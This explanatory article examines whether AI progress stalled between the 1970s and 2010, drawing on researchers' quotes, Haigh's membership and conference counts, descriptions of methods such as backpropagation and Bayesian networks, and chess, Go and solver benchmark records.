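# Was AI Progress Slow Before 2010? The Evidence on the Pace of AI and How It Has Been Judged

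## The story of a lull before 2010, and who doubts it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people use their minds to do, such as translating a text or recognising a face. The field got its name in 1956 and has since gone through several rounds of high hopes and disappointment. Many histories of AI describe slow progress from the late 1980s to about 2010, followed by a sudden rise. Some researchers and historians doubt that progress was slow in that period, and others doubt the sudden rise. Leading AI researchers already disagreed in the early 2000s about whether their field was progressing.

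### The usual story

The first AI researchers expected quick success. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Around the same time Herbert Simon, another prominent computer scientist, promised that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) quoted both promises alongside Minsky's 1982 admission that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Between the promises and the admission, the British government and the American defence research agency, DARPA, had cut their support. Researchers came to use the term "AI winter" for a period like this, when money and enthusiasm for AI research fall sharply after disappointed promises.

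Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars on AI. The market collapsed in 1987, and a second AI winter followed. In the usual account, a quiet period came next, when even the term "artificial intelligence" put investors off.

The rise that ended the lull came from neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections. The idea is about as old as the field, but it lost favour after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of the simplest networks. Critics have blamed the book for turning researchers away for many years, though MIT Technology Review's *What Marvin Minsky Still Means for AI* (2016) added that it identified real problems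 that had to be solved before networks could be much use. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the dominant approach after such a network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed test whose scores people use to compare AI systems over time. ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, came out in late 2022, and by 2026 AI was attracting more money and attention than ever before.

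Writers disagree about the dates in this story. Some use "AI winter" for the decade after 1973, others for the years after 1988. The story also relies on a different measure for each period: a fall in spending for the bust, a shortage of famous results for the quiet years, and a test score for the start of the rise.

### Four senses of a lull

Whether there was a lull involves four separate questions. The first is how much governments and companies spent on AI and how much the press wrote about it. The second is how many people worked in the field and joined its societies. The third is what new methods researchers came up with for building AI systems, whether or not those methods worked well at first. The fourth is how well the best systems scored on fixed tests and in contests.

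There can be a lull in one of these without a lull in the others. When funders cut a few large laboratories, most people in the field may never notice, because they work elsewhere. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, found that membership of the main American professional group for AI grew quickly throughout the supposed winter of the 1970s. Spending can also grow quickly while methods don't improve. Minsky thought this happened in the 1980s, when companies were buying expert systems that he regarded as a dead end.

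Benchmark scores can rise without much that is new, and new methods can take years to raise them. Chess is an example of the first. In a July 2006 talk, recorded in notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil said that a chess computer at Carnegie Mellon University had reached about 2400 points in 1988, against about 2800 for the best humans. He attributed the later success of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, to more computing power and better pattern recognition. More computing power requires no new idea about intelligence. Neural networks are an example of the second. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the mid-1980s, but more than two decades passed before such networks beat all other methods at recognising images. Judging the 1980s and 1990s by benchmark scores would therefore have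 missed that work, though the period rates highly for the later importance of its ideas.

So "was progress slow before 2010?" can have up to four different answers, and someone with evidence on one may believe it settles the others.

### Brain-dead, or everywhere

In a May 2003 speech at Boston University, Minsky said that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s". Baard (2003) brought the remark to the public in *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research*, an article for Wired News. The usual story has a boom in the 1980s and a lull only afterwards, but Minsky dismissed the boom as well.

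Minsky judged progress by common-sense reasoning, a computer's ability to grasp what people take for granted, such as that water is wet and fire is hot. Expert systems could match a user's question to a diagnosis or a legal paper, but they lacked ideas that most children have by age three. Minsky complained that builders had to start over for each new kind of problem because earlier systems had accumulated no common-sense knowledge that the next one could use. He thought only Douglas Lenat was working seriously on this gap. Lenat's Cyc project had people type more than a million rules about everyday life into a computer. Minsky was harshest about small robots, on which he thought graduate students were wasting three years of their lives.

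Other researchers whom Baard interviewed rejected this. Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley, co-author of a leading textbook, called the previous fifteen years "a very exciting time for AI" and pointed to advances in learning, vision, robotics and reasoning. That period, 1988 to 2003, covers most of the supposed lull. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon described systems that found very subtle patterns in huge amounts of data, though he left open which research strategy would lead from there to an integrated, autonomous agent.

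Rodney Brooks, who ran the laboratory that Minsky had founded, had disputed the same charge a year before Minsky made it. In *Lord of the Robots*, a 2002 interview in MIT Technology Review, he complained of "this stupid myth out there that A.I. has failed". He cited AI programs that tuned the fuel injection in cars, assigned gates to arriving aircraft, guessed what users of Microsoft software were trying to do, and moved crowds of computer-generated characters in films. He said people used these programs every day without noticing them.

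Kurzweil made the same case in 2005. He wrote that many observers still thought the AI winter was the end of the story, while thousands of AI applications were by then "deeply embedded in the infrastructure of every industry". He added that "the AI winter is long since over", a line that Wikipedia's *AI winter* has quoted. In the 2006 talk he said that there had been very few examples of AI in use fifteen years earlier, in about 1991. If that is right, AI applications spread almost entirely during the period that others remember as a lull.

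None of these commentators was neutral. Minsky had spent much of his career on common-sense reasoning and was in effect complaining that others had abandoned it. Brooks had co-founded a robot company, and Kurzweil had founded several companies that sold pattern recognition. None of them measured the pace of progress either. A list of applications shows that something worked, but not whether the 1990s produced more of them than the 1970s, or how much each one improved.

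Both camps could be right about their facts, since Minsky was judging the distance to a general mind and Brooks was counting useful products. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) reached both verdicts. It judged AI a flop compared with HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which Minsky had been an adviser. But it also judged AI an outstanding success, which nobody had noticed, at getting machines to do jobs that used to need a human mind.

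Their real disagreement was over whether narrow successes lead to more comprehensive systems. Baard's article described researchers as seeing steady accumulation, with each accomplishment feeding into such systems later. Minsky denied that expert systems had worked this way, and their later history supports him. Learning from data turned out differently. Prospect reported in 2002 that neural networks were spotting suspicious spending at nine of the ten largest American credit-card companies, so the technology behind the later rise was already in commercial use during the quiet years. Large neural networks trained on text now handle everyday facts about water and fire that nobody typed in as rules. The method Minsky had doubted went a long way towards the goal he had set, although by 2016 some pioneers of deep learning had come to share his view that networks alone would not be enough, as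 MIT Technology Review noted in its piece on his legacy.

Brooks, who called the failure of AI a myth, also conceded in the April 2002 interview that one of the field's central problems was completely stuck. He said no vision system could look at a table and tell a cell phone from a small clock or a piece of sushi. According to him, nobody had "a clue" how to solve this problem of general object recognition, it was probably impossible to get funding for it, and the field was waiting for an Einstein, or three, to think about it differently. Ten years later, deep learning broke through on a test of this ability.

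### The desert race of 2005

In October 2005 a robot race gave newspapers a reason to write about AI again. DARPA had offered $2 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a 132-mile desert course in under ten hours. Five of the 23 competitors finished, four of them in less than seven and a half hours, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. The best vehicle in the first race, in 2004, had travelled a little over seven miles.

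The New York Times' *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005) presented the race result as the "re-emergence" of a field that had "overpromised and underdelivered" for decades. The article is good evidence that an educated reader in 2005 would have thought AI had gone away, but much weaker evidence that the work had stopped. The newspaper attributed the leap to researchers moving from logic and rules to software that relied on probability and statistics, and a change like that takes years of research before it produces a winning entry.

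A history column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, supports the view that AI changed its basic methods during the lull, before deep learning. According to the column, the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics, and the turn to probability that followed was not at first the work of people who built neural networks.

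The race is weaker evidence about measured performance. Going from seven miles to 132 in about a year and a half is a large gain, but two races make a very short series, and the prize had drawn in new competitors, as DARPA wanted. Its *Report to Congress* (2006) gave as reasons for the contest both reaching beyond the existing community of researchers and directly comparing many competing technologies. A contest that attracts new talent will show faster progress than the field was making before, partly because of the contest itself.

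Press attention was an unreliable measure of AI progress in any case. In March of the same year, newspapers across the United States reported that a new company would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. The computer scientist Peter Kassan, writing in the magazine *Skeptic*, attributed the coverage to the fame of the company's founder, Jeff Hawkins, who had invented the PalmPilot handheld computer. Kassan thought human-level AI was still far off.

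Some journalists had declared an AI revolution before deep learning arrived. Next Nature's *The AI Revolution Is On* (2011), reprinted from Wired, described warehouse robots that brought packers an item every six seconds. It explained that "today's AI doesn't try to re-create the brain" and instead used machine learning and massive data sets to master separate tasks. Brooks and Kurzweil had been describing the same revolution.

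### The AI effect

Brooks and Kurzweil argued that so much success in AI had gone unnoticed because people stop calling something AI once machines can do it, a habit now known as the AI effect. Martha Pollack, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Baard that as soon as researchers solve a problem, people come to see the solution as "just another computer system".

Chess is the standard example. *Minsky slams modern AI* (Mind Hacks, 2005) recounts that people in the 1960s said computers would never beat humans at chess, because chess requires intelligence and computers have none. When computers began to win matches regularly in the 1980s, people argued instead that chess must not require intelligence. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that it had merely searched through huge numbers of moves.

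The effect could make a productive period look empty, because problems stop being called AI once they are solved. The label is left covering mostly things that do not work yet, so someone who looks back over fifteen years for AI successes finds very few under that heading. Researchers made this worse by changing their own labels. According to Prospect, from the late 1980s they gradually gave up the term AI in favour of names such as neural networks, agent technology and case-based reasoning. A count of grants, companies or papers that carry the words "artificial intelligence" will therefore show a decline even if everybody carried on with the same work under another name.

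In a 1991 interview, which TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisited 35 years later, Kurzweil predicted that by the end of the decade "most software will be intelligent, but it won't necessarily be called AI". Because he said this beforehand, he was not making an excuse for a disappointment. But he gave no test for when a piece of software is intelligent, so it is hard to see how the prediction could have failed.

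If successes are invisible by their nature, a shortage of visible ones can never count against the field, and a defender could make the same argument about a decade in which nothing happened. The AI effect also applies to every period, since people took chess programs for granted in the 1990s and take speech recognition for granted now. It can explain why one decade looked emptier than another only if it was stronger in that decade, and neither Brooks nor Kurzweil showed that it was. The relabelling is also sometimes fair. Researchers learned less about general intelligence from programs that won at chess by searching millions of positions than they had expected to in the 1960s.

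A fixed test is a natural way to avoid this difficulty. If a speech recogniser makes fewer errors on the same recordings each year, it has improved, whatever people call it.

Brooks has since come to doubt the boom too. *AI: great expectations* (Brooks, 2025), published in August 2025, reprints a magazine column on AI that he wrote in March 1988, at the start of the supposed lull. In his comments on the column, he describes generative AI, which produces text and images, and humanoid robots as two "maelstroms of hype". This is consistent with his doubts about the lull, because if useful AI had been spreading unnoticed since the 1990s, part of the sudden rise was a rise in how much people noticed. But he also grants that some predictions he had once held up as failures came true in the 37 years after the column.

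## Archives: money, membership and new methods from the 1970s to 2010

Minsky, Brooks and Kurzweil judged the pace of AI largely from their own experience. Historians have since looked for evidence of AI winters in membership lists, conference registers and word counts. Thomas Haigh has published the best-known counts, in a series of columns for Communications of the ACM that began in 2023. According to the *AI History Project* page on his website, he is using the columns to try out material for a short book about AI as a brand name applied to very different technologies. Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, and that the one after the 1980s lasted longer than most accounts say.

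### Membership in the 1970s

Most accounts date the first winter from 1974 to 1980. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh looked for it in the records of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM)'s special interest group for AI. Researchers in the 1970s relied on the group's bulletin for news and research abstracts. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 23 percent a year during what should have been the worst of the winter, slightly faster than in the previous four years.

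That rate is comparable to growth during the deep learning boom. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* calculated that attendance at six of the largest AI conferences grew by 21 percent a year between 2011 and 2018. However, SIGART started from a much smaller base, and joining a society takes less commitment than travelling to a conference.

Computing as a whole was also growing, so SIGART would have gained some members whatever the state of AI. Haigh checked this against total ACM membership, which rose by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and found that one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART by 1978. SIGART's growth is less impressive when compared with the growth in computer science degrees. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to figures in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the next column in the Communications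 of the ACM series. At a steady rate, that is an increase of about two and a half times in five years, not far short of SIGART's. AI may only have kept its share of the young people entering computing, but that would not be a slump, because the profession was growing rapidly.

Haigh's other source was Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. The pause falls in the years that most histories call AI's golden age. This is the weaker of the two sources because it counts books that attack AI as well as books that praise it, and critics published several such books in this period.

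Haigh calls the two series a first step. He suspects that the numbers of course enrolments, researchers and papers would also show steady growth in the 1970s, but he has not published those counts. A few years later, the SIGART Bulletin described American AI research as a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with fewer people, and a scattering of researchers and developers in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. In a membership total, someone in the last group counts as much as a professor at MIT. The total measures how many people were interested in AI, and it could have risen even if no program had improved.

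### Why the leading laboratories remembered a collapse

Some researchers did lose their funding, and they had good reason to remember it. Those working on machine translation were the first. In 1966 the ALPAC committee, sponsored by the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on their progress, and American funding for machine translation largely ended. This was eight years before the AI winter supposedly began, and it affected only one branch of AI research.

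The best-known setback came in Britain, where the Science Research Council, which paid for most university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he described his task as showing how AI looks to a lay person after two months of reading. He divided the field into automation for practical purposes, such as manufacturing or reading printed characters (category A), the use of computers to study the brain and the mind (category C), and work to bridge the two, which mostly meant building robots (category B). He saw value in A and C but thought B had achieved very little. Since B was supposed to unite A and C into a single science of machine intelligence, he doubted that AI was a coherent field.

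His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If each step has ten options, a program that tries every option has to examine ten possibilities to look one step ahead, a hundred for two steps and ten billion for ten steps. Methods that worked on toy problems would therefore fail on realistic ones, and faster computers would help very little. In the 1970s, researchers using new mathematical tools also found that most of their important problems were hard in this sense.

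The report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's private papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, which made him a predictable critic of category B. Haigh writes more bluntly that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but no specific papers.

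Historians disagree about how much damage Lighthill's report did. Bushell (2025), the Royal Society's modern records archivist, calls the impact "seismic" in *Brain boxes* and states that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory set off a wider collapse. Edinburgh also had problems of its own. Bushell describes quarrels over administrative work and access to computers, and Richard Gregory, one of the laboratory's leading figures, left in 1970, before the council commissioned the report. Lighthill never accepted that he had harmed the field. In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, he claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by allowing the university to reorganise it. He was answering two reviewers who had just recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's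 staff and facilities, so his evidence that the work was flourishing is doubtful.

In the United States, the rules for defence funding changed. During the 1960s the defence research agency, then called ARPA, was by far the largest sponsor of AI, reportedly spending more on it than all other funders worldwide. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, which did not have to compete formally for it or commit to particular results. Haigh describes how Congress, worried about military influence over universities, prohibited the agency in 1973 from funding research with no direct military use. The new conditions hurt laboratories that had relied on large, informally agreed contracts.

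However, only a few laboratories had ever had such contracts, and their staff and graduates went on to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs. Haigh illustrates this with the main international AI conference of 1977. It had nearly 1,000 registered participants, but at least six of its nine invited papers came from Herbert Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and people whom Simon or his former student had taught. The best-known histories by AI researchers are also organised around changes in government funding, and they describe the 1970s from the places where that funding fell most. In an interview summarised by TWiT, a podcast network, Haigh conceded that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon went through a funding "frost" but denied that most working researchers faced a crisis.

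Not all AI researchers accept this. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, a paper for the main American AI conference, still describes a first winter, dates it from the mid-1970s to 1980 and names the Lighthill report as its marker. But Senator gives no figures for those years, Bushell gives none for the British cuts, and Haigh has no series for total spending on AI in the 1970s. Both sides could be right if a few rich laboratories lost money while the number of people working elsewhere grew. It is still unclear how much the work depended on those laboratories. If they produced most of the new methods in the 1960s, cutting their budgets could have slowed the field even while its membership nearly tripled.

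### The slump after 1986

Haigh agrees with the usual story that the AI winter after the 1980s was real, and he calls it a two-decade slump. The expert-system boom, which governments had helped fund, collapsed at the end of the decade. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he reports that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and had fully recovered only by the early 2010s. English-language books also mentioned the field less. At the peak in the late 1980s, they mentioned "expert systems" as often as "artificial intelligence". Use of both phrases then fell steeply, and by 2010 mentions of AI were less than a third of their peak and still falling.

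The peak in attendance partly reflects commercial interest in AI. Haigh notes that by 1984 the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was starting to feel like a trade show, full of new companies and job seekers. *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (Buchanan, 2005), by Bruce Buchanan, a founding member and later president of the association, gives a similar picture. The boom raised attendance for enough years to bring the association a substantial income, partly from trade shows and advertising. When companies stopped buying expert systems, the exhibitors had no reason to come back. Part of the fall in attendance after 1986 was therefore a loss of salespeople and visitors, whom the figures do not separate from researchers.

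Universities changed much less. Haigh has found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many established AI professors moved to other subjects. The ACM's model computer science curriculum treated AI as an advanced elective in 1968. By 1991 it listed AI and robotics among ten subject areas that every student should cover, although it gave them only nine hours of lectures. AI became a normal part of a computer science degree in the same years that its commercial market failed. Younger people were more vulnerable, because grants became harder to get and there were fewer places for doctoral students and junior researchers.

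The market for expert-system tools collapsed suddenly, but companies' work on the systems themselves declined more gradually. From 1989 AAAI ran a separate conference for AI applications already in use, and Senator counted the words in its paper titles. "Expert" appeared in 21 of 73 titles from 1989 to 1991 and in 10 of 51 from 1994 to 1996. A title is a rough guide to what a system did, and the numbers are small, but they suggest that expert systems declined rather than disappeared.

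People in the field nonetheless felt the slump. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) described 1993 to 1995 as a period of "identity challenges", when the boom's expectations had gone unmet and members still worried about an AI winter. AAAI responded by trying to write a plan for the field that made realistic promises and that a broad range of researchers could support.

Counts of papers give a more positive picture, but they start late. AI Index (2017), the first annual report of a Stanford-based project, found that researchers were publishing more than nine times as many AI papers a year as in 1996. Computer science as a whole had grown about sixfold, and enrolment in Stanford's introductory AI course had increased elevenfold. These multiples include the first years of the deep-learning boom and start from a year when conference attendance was near its lowest, so they do not show how the early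 1990s compared with the 1980s. The report's charts from 2000 onwards, which are more useful here, show papers and enrolments rising steadily through the 2000s, before investors took notice around 2010. Publishing and teaching, at least, grew during the second half of Haigh's two-decade slump.

Most of these numbers come from the United States or books in English. Haigh cites research on South Korea, where AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and he expects the story will need revising once historians look beyond Britain and America.

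### New methods, 1986 to 2010

Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the old approaches made room for new ones. Until the mid-1980s, the leading laboratories worked mainly on symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to rules written by people. Most of the methods that followed learn from examples instead, and many treat knowledge as uncertain.

**Backpropagation** made it possible to train a neural network with intermediate layers between its input and its output. The difficulty was blame. If the network gives a wrong answer, thousands of connection strengths, or weights, may have contributed to it. Backpropagation runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output and then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule from calculus, to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step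 in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × change in error per unit of change in the weight)

In backpropagation, the backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass, however many weights the network has. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in *Nature* in 1986. Others had worked on earlier versions, but this paper brought it to a wide audience.

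**Bayesian networks** brought probability into the representation of knowledge. Judea Pearl of the University of California developed them from the mid-1980s and set them out in a book in 1988. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a point for each uncertain fact and arrows from causes to effects. Each point has a small table with the probability of that fact for every combination of its direct causes. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the relevant entries:

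P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | its causes) × … × P(xₙ | its causes)

A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts would need more than a billion entries, but a Bayesian network needs only 240 numbers if no fact has more than three direct causes. The network revises its probabilities when evidence arrives. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a disease, and a test is positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who do not. After a positive test, the probability of disease rises from 1 percent to about 15 percent. Earlier expert systems also attached degrees of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated them from arbitrary rules. Stuart Russell, who had defended the field against Minsky in 2003, said that within a few years leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps had adopted a probabilistic approach.

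**Statistical speech recognition** began at IBM in the 1970s, during the supposed first winter, and became practical during the next one. Most researchers believed that a computer would have to understand a sentence in order to transcribe it. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM looked for the most probable sentence instead. For a given recording, its system searched for the word sequence with the highest value of

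P(words) × P(sound | words)

The first term is how likely the words are in ordinary English, which the system estimates by counting which words follow which in a large body of text. The second is how likely those words are to produce the recorded sound. It is calculated with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Text was hard to find before the web, and IBM got much of it from 100 million words of legal documents it had digitized while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary computers could transcribe continuous speech with software sold in shops.

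In the late 1980s IBM applied the same reasoning to translation. To translate a French sentence, its system looked for an English sentence that was both probable as English and likely to correspond to the French. It learned the correspondences from large collections of texts available in both languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. This method revived machine translation, which ALPAC had nearly ended in the United States, without requiring a theory of meaning. By about 1992, statistical methods were mainstream in language research.

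**Convolutional networks** are neural networks for images. A small grid of weights slides across the picture and detects the same feature, such as a short stroke, at every position. The network therefore needs far fewer weights than one that learns each position separately, and it still recognises a digit that has moved slightly to one side. Later layers combine strokes into larger shapes. Bell Labs began applying neural networks to handwritten ZIP codes in the mid-1980s, with training data from the US Postal Service. Yann LeCun later became one of the main creators of its digit-recognition system. In 1996, after successful field trials, the technology went into commercial machines that read bank cheques.

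**Long short-term memory** networks process sequences, such as speech or text. Ordinary networks for sequences are hard to train because backpropagation has to pass the error back through every time step. If each step shrinks the error by a tenth, less than one part in thirty thousand remains after a hundred steps, and the network cannot learn from anything that long ago. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber added a memory cell that carries its contents from step to step almost unchanged. The network also learns how to operate gates that control when the cell takes in new information and when it passes information on.

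Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues, also at Bell Labs, developed **support vector machines** in the first half of the 1990s. These sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary with the widest possible gap on either side. Only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine its position. When no straight boundary exists, a formula called a kernel compares examples as if they had many more dimensions, where a flat boundary may be possible, without calculating their coordinates in those dimensions. Training always finds the single best boundary, whereas a neural network can settle on a poor solution. This was attractive when data and computing power were limited, and it helps explain why, as Haigh reports, neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s despite a burst of interest in the mid-1990s.

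This is an impressive list for a period of supposed stagnation, but it was made with hindsight, and people remember these methods because they succeeded. Haigh also describes artificial life, the study of self-reproducing programs, which a 1996 textbook treated as part of one of the three main approaches to AI but which faded as a field. Genetic algorithms, which repeatedly recombine the better of many candidate solutions, attracted similar excitement but never became as central as neural networks. Nobody has counted inventions by decade in a way that would show whether 1986 to 2010 was unusually productive or normal.

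The Turing Award shows how much the date of judgement matters. The ACM gave no award for AI between 1995 and 2010, and Haigh counts this as part of the winter. It then honoured Pearl in 2011 and Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in 2018, in large part for work done during that gap. The ACM also gave no award for AI from 1976 to 1993, which includes the whole expert-system boom, so a run of years without one is poor evidence of a winter.

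### The same work under other names

Researchers did not call much of this work AI, which is one reason the period looks so empty. At a panel in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which expectations collapsed, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Much of that came true. Senator, who worked through the period, lists "decision support" and "optimization" among the terms researchers used in proposals instead. In the 1990s, companies that had sold rule-based programs as expert systems went on selling the same basic idea as "business logic".

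The American government did the same. Its Strategic Computing program, begun in 1983, had promised machine intelligence for military use. Galanos, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, points out in the unpublished paper *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* that a 1989 plan for continuing the program replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" in its statement of goals.

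Some of these researchers had never been welcome under the old name, so fear of losing grants does not explain all of it. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, recalled that AI had established itself by "attacking and excluding apparent pretenders to the throne of intelligence". He listed pattern recognition, neural networks and even probability theory among the pretenders. One leading textbook of the early 1980s never mentioned neural networks, although its author specialised in machine learning and computer vision, and another dismissed them in two sentences. The 1986 paper on backpropagation does not use the term "AI". Researchers in these areas built their own community, and their main conference, now called NeurIPS, started in 1987 and by the 2010s had become much larger than AAAI's.

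Others worked in places where the label "AI" meant little. ARPA had classified its 1970s speech recognition program as AI, but Jelinek's group at IBM did not think of its work that way. Many specialists in pattern recognition had trained as engineers or physicists. In Britain, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had worked alongside Michie at Edinburgh, sided with Lighthill. In his published reply to Lighthill, he introduced the term "cognitive science" for the use of computers to study the mind, and he continued to do important work on computer vision under that heading.

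Researchers kept avoiding the term "AI" after the AI winter that had encouraged the habit. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet, the image collection used in deep learning's 2012 breakthrough, did not mention AI. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its program committee, but few were interested.

All this weakens the word counts and, to a lesser but still noticeable extent, the attendance figures. Two general conferences had once dominated, but by the early 2010s Haigh's total was spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. General conferences never regained their dominance, and someone who followed only AAAI might have thought that the AI winter was still going on. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, recorded 1,289 participants at AAAI's conference in 2016 and 1,833 in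 2017, while six of the largest AI conferences together drew more than 27,000 in 2018.

### Disputes over the word "winter"

Galanos goes further than Haigh and wants to drop the seasons altogether. Galanos argues that the word "winter" wrongly suggests the technology lay dormant, when researchers were carrying on under other names, often in other disciplines. The paper draws on existing histories and has no new figures, so it supports Haigh's account of the labels but is not independent evidence of how many people were working in the field. VUB (2026), the Free University of Brussels' announcement of a book by Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, takes a related position. It presents the history of AI as a network of ideas that keep crossing and changing their meaning, rather than as the usual series of breakthroughs.

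Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose history of the Strategic Computing program both Haigh and Galanos use, conclude that AI did fall into a winter when judged by the program's promise of a general-purpose intelligent system. But they also find AI components throughout modern life, from cars to medical devices, and trace some of them to the program.

Even those who accept the winter after the 1980s date it differently. Senator ends it in the mid-1990s, Wikipedia puts the low point of enthusiasm in the early 1990s, and Haigh's attendance figures fall until about 1999. These dates may differ partly because each source counts different things. Senator's history of AI includes data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases. Senator places it in the 2000s, the "era of big data", but notes that its annual conference began in 1995. Data mining relied on machine learning, and AAAI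 sponsored the conference at first, but the subject soon had its own name and meetings. If data mining belongs to AI, the field was already gaining a new branch in the mid-1990s.

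## Contest and benchmark records before and around 2010

Scores on fixed tests can show whether AI systems were improving, which membership lists and word counts cannot. Long records of these scores exist for chess, speech recognition, face recognition and a few other tasks. Some scores rose steadily through the supposed lull, and others flattened. For several tasks, whether progress looks slow depends on the scale used.

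### Six fields compared

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) brought many of these records together. Katja Grace was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know how fast software might improve once AI systems were improving it, so she looked at how fast it had improved in the past. She covered game playing, logic problems, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) and machine learning, and described the result as "a collection of first glances".

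Chess has one of the longest records. Players and programs have an Elo rating, a number calculated from their results against opponents of known strength. The difference between two ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger side will win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. At that rate, the best program in a typical year could expect to score about 57 percent against the best one from a year earlier and about 76 percent against the best one from four years earlier.

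Chess progress did not slow down during the supposed lull. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests programs by playing them against each other, and its ratings rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007. Grace also quotes a 1994 estimate that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. This steady progress makes Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov look less sudden. At 50 points a year, a program with the 2400 rating that Kurzweil reported for 1988 would reach 2850 by 1997, just above his figure for the best humans. Ratings from computer lists and human tournaments are not strictly comparable, and Deep Blue ran on special hardware, so the close match between this projection and Deep Blue's win is partly luck.

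Computers also became much faster over these decades, and Grace had to work out how much of the gain came from better programs. One way is to have a program play a copy of itself that searches less deeply, as Ken Thompson did in the 1970s with his program BELLE. He found that looking one level further ahead was worth about 200 points up to a rating of 2000, and less above that. Each extra level takes about six times the computing speed. Another way is to run old and new programs on the same machine. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, rated about 200 points below a later version on equal hardware, so the software had improved.

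Chess programmers' rule of thumb was that each doubling of processor speed added 60 points to a program's rating. If speed doubles every two years, faster hardware accounts for about 30 of the 50 points gained each year, and better software accounts for the other 20. Grace called her estimates very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain.

In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, so the number of stones a program needs measures its strength. Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and again faster hardware seems to explain about half of this gain. The early record is rough. Each year until 2000, the best program could play strong teenagers for prize money. The handicap at which programs won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during a separate three-year period. David Fotland, who wrote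 one of the leading programs, warned that ratings from before programs began playing on a public internet server were poor.

Gains were faster in mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. A developer tested versions of one solver, CPLEX, dating from 1991 to 2007 on the same 1,852 practical problems, apparently on fixed hardware, so the whole gain came from software. Grace concluded that such solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year. Few people would have called this AI, although "optimization" was among the terms that AI researchers used in their grant proposals during the AI winter. Progress was also uneven. For one class of simpler problems, better software brought a 3,300-fold speedup before 2004 and then very little until 2011.

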